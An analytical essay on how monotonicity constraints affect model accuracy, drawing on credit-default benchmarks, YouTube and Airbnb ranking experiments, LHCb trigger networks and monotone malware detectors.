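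XGBoost has a different weakness. Its faster methods save time by considering only a limited number of places to split. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* warns that the constraints may rule out all of them, leaving trees "unnecessarily shallow". Letting XGBoost consider more places reduces the problem.

### Five datasets, three libraries

Koklev used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each dataset and library, the constrained and unconstrained models had the same inputs, the same training cases and the same test cases. The price of monotonicity in AUC is

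(AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints × 100%.

If the AUC falls from 0.800 to 0.792, for example, the relative loss is 1%. This measure slightly understates losses, because random ranking already gives an AUC of 0.5. The same fall is 2.7% of the model's advantage over random ranking.

Koklev also measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). A lower score is better, so here the loss in accuracy is the percentage by which the score rises. The AUC and Brier figures in the table are averages over the three libraries.

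| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC loss | Brier score worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

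To see how much of this could be chance, Koklev redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times and recalculated the AUC loss each time, scoring both models on the same cases. In ten of the 15 comparisons, the 95% interval for the loss lay above zero. On Lending Club, with 225,277 test cases, even a loss of 0.1% was detectable for two of the libraries. On the German data, with 300 test cases, no difference was distinguishable from zero, and CatBoost did slightly better with the constraints than without them.

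These intervals account only for random variation in the test sample. Koklev split each dataset once, so the intervals don't measure how much the loss in accuracy would change with different training cases or another training run.

The result for Give Me Some Credit extends the evidence from the small neural networks that Chen and Ye tested to boosted trees. The dataset includes the same three counts of late payments, and the boosted trees lost only about 0.2%. But Koklev constrained each count separately and did not require a long delay to weigh at least as much as a short one, so the effect of that pairwise order on the accuracy of boosted trees remains unmeasured.

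The accuracy loss on the Polish dataset is much larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the companies that failed. Precision is the share of flagged companies that go bankrupt, and recall is the share of bankruptcies that the model flags. The area under the curve averages precision over all levels of recall, and the constraints reduced it by about 14% to 16%, depending on the library.

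A model can rank companies badly at the top of the list and lose little AUC, because AUC counts all pairs equally. The Polish test set has about 148 bankruptcies among 3,151 companies, which makes about 444,000 pairs of one bankrupt and one healthy company. Suppose one model ranks 50 bankrupt companies highest and 50 healthy companies next, and a second model swaps those two groups but is otherwise identical. The swap reverses 2,500 pairs, so the AUC falls by only about half a percentage point. But an analyst who could investigate just 50 companies would find 50 bankruptcies with the first model and none with the second.

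Koklev treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how well a model separates risky cases from safe ones. A model that gave every Polish company the average risk of 4.7% would be perfectly calibrated but have a poor Brier score. The fall in precision suggests that much of the 12.9% comes from worse separation. A bank couldn't fix that by rescaling the probabilities, which can correct calibration but can't improve the ranking.

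### If the rule is true, some ordered model is at least as good

A theorem in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) helps to interpret these losses. When the true relationship is monotone but the estimate is not, sorting the estimated values into order never takes them further from the truth overall, and usually brings them closer. This holds for any estimation method and any amount of data.

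Suppose borrowers with zero, one and two late payments have true risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.

| Late payments | True risk | Estimate | Estimate after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Total squared error | | 0.0132 | 0.0012 |

Swapping two estimates that are in the wrong order can't increase their total squared error. Let the true values be s ≤ t and the estimates a > b. The swap changes the error from (a − s)² + (b − t)² to (b − s)² + (a − t)², a fall of 2(a − b)(t − s), which is zero if s = t and positive otherwise. In the table, the fall is 2 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.012, which is the whole improvement. Sorting a longer list is a series of such swaps, so it can't increase the error either.

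Sorting is one of several repairs with this property. Isotonic regression replaces values that are out of order with their average, so the 0.28 and 0.22 would both become 0.25, giving a total error of 0.0054. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that sorting does better when the true curve is steep, and averaging when it is flat. Their result also extends to several inputs. The builder sorts along one input at a time, for every combination of the others, and the error can't rise at any step.

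The theorem weights every input value equally, but a lender cares about the error averaged over borrowers. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have one late payment and a true risk of 0.20, and the model predicts 0.21. Another ten borrowers have two late payments and a true risk of 0.30, but the model predicts 0.05. Sorting would assign 0.05 to the 1,000 borrowers, making the predictions much worse for nearly everyone. Isotonic regression weighted by group size would assign about 0.208 to all of them. When the true risks follow the required order, this weighted version can't raise the squared error averaged over borrowers.

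So if the rule is true, an unconstrained model always has an ordered counterpart that is at least as accurate on average. This applies most directly to the Brier score, whose expected value is the squared error against the true risk plus noise that no model can remove. A measured loss from a constraint must then have at least one of these causes:

- The rule is false somewhere. With the model's other inputs fixed, the true risk sometimes moves in the direction that the constraint forbids.
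- The training method failed to find a good ordered model, for example because of a crude ceiling or badly chosen settings.
- The loss is due to chance, in the test cases, the split of the data or the training run.

XGBoost's documentation includes an example where the monotonicity constraint doesn't match the data. In its artificial data, the output rises by 5 overall as one input goes from 0 to 1, but a wave added to the trend makes it fall five times along the way, by about 1.5 each time. These falls are real, because the data has almost no noise. An unconstrained model reproduces the wave, while a constrained model flattens it, capturing the overall rise but missing the falls.

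### Constraints imposed backwards

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the predicted risk. The average AUC loss was 8.6%, compared with 0.9% under the intended constraints, and the Brier score was 11.0% worse on average, compared with 3.0%.

| Dataset | AUC loss, intended constraints | AUC loss, reversed constraints |
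|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

Koklev concludes that the intended directions match the data. This is convincing for Give Me Some Credit and Lending Club, and it agrees with the similar check on the prostate cancer model. But the test reverses all the constraints on a dataset at once, so it can't show that each direction is right. If eight of nine are right, reversing all nine will still greatly worsen the model's performance.

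The reversed models also indicate how much the constrained inputs matter. By the ablation-gap argument, a reversed model should lose no more accuracy than those inputs contribute. So on Give Me Some Credit, the six constrained inputs probably contribute at least 21% of the AUC, and constraining them in the correct direction lowered it by only 0.2%. This result is much more informative than the near-tie between the law school models.

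On the Polish dataset, by contrast, the intended constraints reduced accuracy more than half as much as the reversed ones did. Koklev suggests that a builder may need to reconsider a constraint that reduces accuracy about as much as its reverse. Of the four datasets with clear results, the Polish one comes closest to that description.

### Why the Polish loss is so large

Koklev's main explanation is that the Polish models had many constraints for a moderate amount of data, but the other datasets don't support this very well. Give Me Some Credit has constraints on 60% of its inputs, close to the Polish data's 64%, and lost very little. Koklev suggests that the number of constraints relative to the sample size may matter more. But the Polish and German data have nearly the same ratio, at 5.6 and 5.7 constraints per thousand training cases, and the average loss on the German data was only 0.3%.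 The German estimates are imprecise, but for two of the three libraries their intervals exclude a loss as large as 2.4%.

The explanation also fits poorly with the theory. When data are scarce, an unconstrained model makes more mistakes from noise, so there are more mistakes for a true constraint to remove. Koklev cites work by Altendorf and colleagues in which monotonicity improved accuracy for this reason. A moderate sample could worsen the loss if the training method is too restrictive, but it shouldn't make the Brier score 13% worse when the constraints are true.

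A more likely explanation is that some of the rules are false for these inputs. The 64 inputs are mostly financial ratios, and many are calculated from the same quantities. A company's equity is its assets minus its liabilities, so these four constrained inputs are all functions of a single number. Both companies in the table have assets of 100.

| Liabilities | Liabilities ÷ assets | Equity ÷ assets | Assets ÷ liabilities | Equity ÷ liabilities |
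|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

No company can change one of these ratios and keep the other three fixed, so a counterexample pair for any of them would include a company that can't exist. The overlap does little harm in this group because the ratios always move together and Koklev constrains all four so that more debt means more risk.

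The overlap can also reverse the meaning of a constraint. Two of the constrained inputs are gross profit divided by assets, and gross profit plus interest divided by assets. Koklev requires that a higher value of either never raise the predicted risk, which is sensible for each ratio on its own because more profit is a good sign. But if the first ratio is fixed, the second can rise only when the company pays more interest relative to its assets. The constraint then prevents that increase from raising the predicted risk. The model may still account for the extra interest through a third ratio, operating profit divided by financial expenses, which falls as interest rises. But the 41 constraints cover many overlapping ratios, and for some of them there may be no other input that corrects the problem.

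One rule is doubtful even without any overlap. Koklev requires that predicted risk never fall as long-term liabilities divided by equity rises. With long-term liabilities of 30, the ratio is 0.6 for a company with equity of 50 and 3 for one with equity of 10. If the company owes more than it owns and its equity is −10, the ratio is −3. The model then cannot rate this company riskier than the one with equity of 50 if their other inputs are equal. It can still detect insolvency from other inputs, but the rule has the wrong direction for companies that are especially likely to go bankrupt. Errors on such companies would mainly affect the top of the ranking, where the precision-recall area fell most.

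Nobody has tested this explanation. A model builder could remove the constraints on overlapping ratios, or use a few ratios that can vary independently, and see whether the loss in accuracy disappears.

The training method may account for part of the loss. Koklev tuned four settings for each model but not LightGBM's constraint method, so LightGBM probably used its crude default. It lost the most AUC on the Polish data, 2.9%, compared with 2.3% for XGBoost and 2.0% for CatBoost. However, the intervals overlap heavily, and LightGBM lost nothing on Lending Club. Repeating the Polish comparison with LightGBM's most exact method would show how much the default contributes to the loss.

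Koklev also tuned the constrained and unconstrained models separately, so they differ in more than the constraint. For the Polish data, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees of depth 3 and the best constrained one had 500 trees of depth 6. A bank would likewise tune whichever model it meant to use, but part of the loss of accuracy could come from the tuning. That part appears small, because the two CatBoost models both had trees of depth 5 and fairly similar numbers of them, and the constraints still worsened the Brier score by 13.0%.

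Chance in the test sample can't explain the result, because the intervals for the Brier score begin at about 6% for all three libraries. The libraries used the same split, so an unusual set of training companies could have affected all of them, but it would have to be very unusual to explain the result.

### A doubtful rule about credit limits

In the 2020 experiment on the Taiwanese card data, six constraints on late payment lowered a GAM's test accuracy by 1.16 percentage points, but it was unclear whether the loss was real. Koklev found an AUC loss of 0.8% to 1.2% on the same data, with an interval above zero for each library. Accuracy and AUC losses aren't comparable, but a small loss on these data now looks more likely to be real.

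The loss in accuracy may come from a constraint other than the one on late payments. Koklev kept those six constraints and added three, on the amount of credit, education and marital status. Under the first of these, a higher credit limit may never lower the predicted risk. Koklev's reason is that larger limits go with "higher absolute default risk". A larger limit does mean that the bank loses more if the customer defaults, but the model predicts only whether the customer will default. Banks usually give their highest limits to the customers they consider safest. If the bank judged risk well, a high limit is a sign of low risk, and the constraint has the wrong direction. The trained model would then make little use of an informative input.

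Koklev says that the directions were checked against the training data, and the reversed constraints did lose much more accuracy on this dataset. As noted above, that test can't show whether any one of the nine constraints has the right direction. The constraint on marital status is also odd because, like TensorFlow's tutorial, it treats the codes for married, single and other as steps on a scale. Testing only the six constraints on late payment would show how much they reduce accuracy by themselves.

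### Who bears the loss

A small average loss in accuracy can still be concentrated among particular borrowers. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) also trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without constraints. The constrained model predicted somewhat less well. The constraints moved individual predictions towards the average and lowered the predicted risk more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid.

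They conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. That follows for risky borrowers, since a lower predicted risk makes approval easier. But a lender that relied on these predictions would underestimate its losses on risky borrowers, and some would get loans they can't repay, a harm that looking only at access misses. A borrower whose very low predicted risk rose towards the average might also pay a higher interest rate.

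It is harder to say what lenders gain from the constraints, because Koklev reports the accuracy lost on each dataset but doesn't count the violations in the unconstrained models. The paper plots only two inputs, repayment status in Taiwan and the FICO credit score at Lending Club. In both plots, the unconstrained XGBoost model has local dips or wiggles that the constrained one lacks.

This matters most where the constraints barely lower accuracy. With more than 800,000 training cases and eight inputs, the unconstrained Lending Club model may already have been nearly monotone, leaving the constraints little to change. Or it may have violated monotonicity for many unusual applicants, who are too small a share of the data to affect the AUC. In the bladder cancer trial, the constraints cut the violation rate from 47.5% to zero without measurably lowering the AUC, so a negligible loss of AUC does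 not show that violations were rare. Koklev's models could be given the same one-step test without retraining.

### Older benchmarks that disagree

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to constraints. Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, compared five classifiers designed for ordered classes with three ordinary ones on 15 real datasets. The five did not meaningfully outperform the ordinary ones, and those that guaranteed monotonicity did not meaningfully outperform even a classifier based on the majority class.

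That result is much worse than any of Koklev's, and false rules alone are unlikely to explain it. A monotone classifier can always predict the most common class for everyone, so the constraint never forces it to do worse than that. Any helpful ordered pattern it finds would let it do better. If several methods failed to find one across 15 datasets, the methods themselves may well be at fault, though noisy data or wrongly chosen directions could also have contributed.

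*Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms* (Ben-David, 1995) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by one of the same researchers. When decision trees chose their splits based on monotonicity as well as error, they broke the order significantly less often and were no less accurate. This method discouraged violations but still allowed them where the data strongly favoured them. Today's boosting libraries prevent violations altogether, and on the two largest credit datasets this reduced the AUC by 0.2% or less.

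## Systems that meet data unlike their training data

The accuracy figures for the credit models come from test cases from the same source as the training cases, but many systems are used on data unlike their training data. A video site trains its model on videos it has already shown, then has to rank all the others. A particle detector has to register particles that nobody has seen before, and an antivirus program has to catch malware that its writers have changed to avoid detection. Good test accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will perform in such cases. A monotonicity constraint still holds for them, because it covers every possible input, but that doesn't guarantee better predictions.

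### Videos missing from the click logs

In the best-known commercial example, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, 2016) trained models to rank the videos that a YouTube user might want to watch next. Each model had twelve inputs, such as how often people had watched the candidate video and the current one in the same session. In the constrained models, raising any input could never lower a video's score.

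The training data were 400 million pairs of videos from YouTube's click records. In half the pairs, a user had clicked a suggestion below the top one, and the clicked video counted as better than the one directly above it. In the other half, the clicked video counted as better than one that the existing system had ranked ten places lower, which kept the new ranking close to the old one.

On test pairs from the same records, the unconstrained model was about 0.5% better at picking the preferred video. But in live trials, where the models had to rank all videos, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement.

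Gupta and colleagues blame the click records, which cover a small part of the input space densely and the rest thinly. Users can click only on videos that YouTube shows them, and YouTube shows the ones its existing system ranks highly. The models were look-up tables, which store a score at each point of a coarse grid and interpolate between the points. Each stored score affects predictions as far as the next grid point, so training can set a score in a thinly covered region to whatever improves the fit in a nearby dense region.

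In this invented example, the only input is a video's freshness, from 0 to 1, and the table stores a score for each end of that range. The old system never showed the newest videos and showed the oldest only if they were unusually good.

| Freshness | True chance that a user enjoys the video | Chance in the logs | Unconstrained table | Constrained table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
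| 0.2 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| 1 | 80% | no data | 40% | 49% |

The unconstrained table fits the logs perfectly but ranks the newest videos last, although users would enjoy them most. The constrained table fits slightly worse and ranks them level with the others, which is better, but its prediction for them is still far too low.

More data from the same source would hardly help. In the YouTube experiment, accuracy on the click records was very good with 500,000 training pairs and rose only slightly as the number of pairs grew from 10 million to 400 million. Gupta and colleagues explain that only a small fraction of the table's 531,441 stored scores affected predictions in the dense region.

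The live result is hard to judge because they don't report how large the gain was, which measures of engagement improved, how long the trials ran or whether the gain was statistically significant. They are also cautious about the cause, writing that the discrepancy "appears to be" due to biased sampling.

The gain has other possible explanations. In the comparison on click data, the constrained models were trained on each pair ten times and the unconstrained ones only once, so the constraint wasn't the only difference. The constraints may also have added a goal that clicks don't capture. Gupta and colleagues suggest requiring that a fresher video never score lower, because users may click on familiar videos even though they want fresh ones in the long run. If the tested models had such a constraint, part of the gain came from a better goal. So the experiment is decent evidence that test accuracy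 can favour the wrong model, but weaker evidence of why.

Constraints can also raise accuracy on test data. Gupta and colleagues had only 8,000 training cases, many of them hard, for a model that decided whether two descriptions referred to the same business. The constraints raised its test accuracy from 81.4% to 81.9%, probably by preventing it from fitting noise.

### Gaps and edges

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, tested how networks behave where they have no training data. They drew points from a rising logarithmic curve and added noise that grew with the input. They left out either a stretch in the middle or everything beyond a certain point, then trained constrained and unconstrained networks from ten random initializations each.

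The unconstrained networks fitted the noise. Beyond the last training point, their direction depended mostly on the noise in the last one or two points, and inside the gap they were even less predictable. The constrained networks kept rising everywhere, even when the last few points strongly suggested a fall. Kitouni and colleagues show this in plots but give no error figures.

Their constrained networks also had a limit on how fast the output could change. For any two inputs x and y, they first train a network g that satisfies

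|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ · (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + …).

The builder chooses λ, known as the Lipschitz constant, and training enforces the limit by scaling down weights that are too large. A small error in measuring the inputs can then change the output only slightly. To add monotonicity, they add λ times each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (the sum of the constrained inputs).

When a constrained input rises by one unit, g can fall by at most λ, and the added term rises by exactly λ, so f can't fall. It also can't rise by more than 2λ.

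Monotonicity limits a model's output much more tightly inside a gap in the data than beyond the edge of the data. Suppose a model with one input gives 1.1 at an input of 3 and 1.8 at 6, close to the true logarithms, and has no data in between. If the model is monotone, its output must stay between 1.1 and 1.8 across the gap. If the data end at 6, however, monotonicity requires only that the output at 10 be at least 1.8. With λ = 1, as in the experiment, the output can rise by at most 2 per unit of input, so it can be no higher than 1.8 + 2 × 4 = 9.8 at 10. The true value is 2.3, so the model could satisfy both constraints and still be badly wrong.

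When a model has several inputs, the bounds inside a gap apply only between cases that match on all the other inputs. Real data rarely contain such pairs, so the protection is usually weaker than in this example.

### Particles that nobody has seen

Kitouni and colleagues designed these networks for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The collisions produce far more data than anyone can store, so a system called a trigger decides in real time which data to keep and permanently discards the rest.

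This trigger looks for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark, which can travel about a centimetre before they decay. A decay is more promising if it happens well away from the collision and its products have high momentum across the beam. But decays with extreme values of either are more often background. For example, the software sometimes reconstructs a particle that never existed, which can appear to have very high momentum. An unconstrained network trained on simulated collisions therefore learned to reject the decays furthest from the collision.

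That was the best policy for keeping known decays, because few of these particles live long enough to travel so far. But physicists often find the longest-lived ones the most interesting. Many theories of dark matter and other new physics also predict undiscovered particles that behave similarly but live longer. The training data can't cover all of these undiscovered particles, and the unconstrained network would probably have discarded them.

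Kitouni and colleagues therefore required that the score never fall as the decay occurred farther from the collision or as the momentum of its products increased. The constraint overrides an accurate pattern in the data because the physicists care more about some particles than others. This makes it closer to the admissions constraints, which were based on social norms, than to a correction for noise.

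In a simplified version with two inputs, the share of known decays that the trigger kept fell by a few percent under the constraint. But the trigger was about equally likely to keep a particle at all lifetimes above a few trillionths of a second. Constrained boosted trees could do this too, but their scores changed in jumps, which would complicate later measurements. The network also ran four times faster than the baseline boosted trees.

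LHCb adopted the design for Run 3, the collider's third period of data-taking. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, describe its use in a later stage of the trigger. Their network for pairs of particle tracks has nine inputs, four of them constrained. They compared it with an unconstrained network of the same size on a kind of simulated decay left out of training. The constrained network kept more of the decays that occurred far from the collision and about as many of the others.

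This comparison doesn't show how much the constraint reduced performance, if at all. Delaney and colleagues set both networks to keep the same overall share of these decays, so any reduction would have appeared as more background, and they don't report background levels.

Even the constrained network kept a smaller share of decays at the largest flight distances. Flight distance wasn't among the constrained inputs, and particles that fly further also tend to look more like background on other unconstrained inputs. A longer lifetime changes several inputs at once, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a change.

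*Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new networks outperform the boosted trees LHCb used in the previous run, while meeting stricter limits on speed and data volume. Because the whole method changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of monotonicity. The main intended benefit, keeping particles that nobody has discovered, is still untested outside simulations.

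### Malware padded with harmless content

In malware detection, attackers deliberately change the data. An ordinary detector weighs signs of malice against signs of harmlessness, so an attacker may be able to hide a malicious program by adding harmless-looking content. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed a detector whose suspicion score can't fall when someone adds content (*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, 2018).

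The defence works only if attackers can't easily change the inputs in the other direction. Incer and colleagues therefore dropped the inputs that attackers could change freely, which left about half of the original 200,000. Their records covered more than a million programs. In tests that imitated real use, they trained the detector on earlier records and tested it on later ones. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector.

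Incer and colleagues call this gap the cost of security. Some of it comes from dropping inputs that the ordinary detector could use. The rest comes from the constraint, which prevents a detector from counting added harmless content as evidence of safety, even though that evidence is useful when nobody is trying to deceive the detector. An ordinary test therefore measures the performance lost to the defence but not the protection it provides.

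Combining the two detectors works better than using either alone. Incer and colleagues classed a program as malware if either detector flagged it, which caught 73% of malware at about the same false alarm rate. An attacker who can only add content still can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector catches. Microsoft has used monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its antivirus software since late 2018. About a year after the original study, the company said one of these models was protecting about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

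How much a monotonicity constraint hurts performance depends on the data and the measure. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports about 99% accuracy for monotone detectors on a small set of PDF files, with false alarms on under 2% of harmless files. The ordinary network's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.9%, but it raised false alarms on just 0.07% of harmless files. A monotone detector with a rate near 2% would raise more than twenty times as many.

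Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested malware detectors on Android apps over 30 months. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding a monotonicity constraint to three existing kinds of detector lowered F1 by 23% to 65%. Their own design evaluates each feature separately and keeps the strongest evidence instead of adding it all up. It can also use features that first appeared after training. The constraint lowered its F1 by 20%, but it still beat ten of the twelve existing detectors when there were no attacks. No attack in their tests got past any of the monotone detectors.

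Those attacks could only add content. Herzog and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove signs of malice or tamper with the training data.

A monotone malware detector can still be evaded if attackers can lower its inputs, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the constraint. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector is safe from a given set of changes if those changes can only raise its inputs and its score never falls when the inputs rise. The paper also tests a standard set of inputs, some of which can fall when an attacker adds content. On these inputs, a monotone network that fully satisfied its constraint withstood the attacks for 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network.

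Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse: any detector that resists such changes can be rewritten as a monotone model with suitably transformed inputs. Monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out a good robust detector. However, their proof constructs the new inputs from the scores of an already robust detector, so it doesn't help find one.

### The right order with the wrong predictions

A model can go out of date even if its constraint holds for all inputs. Incer and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on records up to March 2013 and tested them on later malware without retraining.

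| Detector | Malware caught, March 2013 | False alarms, March 2013 | Malware caught, June 2014 | False alarms, June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 57% | 1.0% | 44% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 68% | 0.9% | 47% | 3.8% |

The monotone detector's detection rate fell less than the ordinary detector's, but the monotone detector still ended up catching less malware and raising more false alarms. It stayed monotone throughout, but it still needed retraining.

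Enforcing a true order can worsen the predictions that matter most in use. Suppose the true risks for two kinds of case are 0.20 and 0.30. A model trained on 1,000 cases of the first kind and ten of the second estimates 0.35 for the first, because the records are biased, and 0.30 for the second, which is correct. These estimates are in the wrong order, and replacing both with their weighted average, about 0.35, makes the second one wrong too. If most cases in use are of the second kind, the constraint has made the model worse. The theorem on sorting estimates doesn't rule this out, because it limits the total error over all inputs, not the error for each one.

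The bias in the records caused both the reversal and the damage here. A builder can use a constraint to detect a problem in the data, but not to decide which estimate to trust.

### When cheaper was not better

A false constraint does harm wherever it applies, even where a model has enough data to learn the true relationship. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a very popular video will eventually "flare out", at which point a constraint that more views never lower its score will be wrong. They suggest a single-peak constraint for such inputs.

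Airbnb lost bookings in live tests when it made its search ranking favour lower prices. The rule had seemed plausible because guests tended to book places cheaper than the typical search result. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways the company tried to impose it. The table compares each new model with the network Airbnb was already using.

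| New model | Average price of results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Score always falls with price, separately from other inputs | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Score always falls with price, which can interact with other inputs | not reported | −1.6% |
| Training penalty that favours cheaper places | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| No price rule, but a new design that compares each place with an ideal one for the search | −2.3% | +0.6% |

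The penalty had seemed harmless beforehand because Haldar and colleagues chose its weight so that the model ranked logged results as well as the old network did. But that test only reordered the top results in the logs, whereas the live model had to rank every available place. The penalty's harm therefore didn't show up in Airbnb's logs, just as the benefit of constraints hadn't shown up in YouTube's.

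Haldar and colleagues concluded that monotonicity in price was "too strict a constraint", but when they later took places from real searches and varied only the price of each, the old network already gave lower scores at higher prices. If it mostly obeyed the rule, enforcing the rule should have changed little, so some of the lost bookings may have come from the structure of the new networks. They suspected this of the model that kept price separate, because it fitted even the training data worse.

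The penalty also used a different rule, the strong version of monotonicity, which rewarded the model for scoring the cheaper of two places higher, whatever else differed between them. But a guest who prefers the cheaper of two identical flats may still pay more for a better one.

There is some evidence that even the weaker rule was false, because in the design that raised bookings, the score no longer always fell as the price rose. Guests may distrust a price that is far too low for the area. However, the new design also differed from the old network in other ways that could explain the extra bookings.
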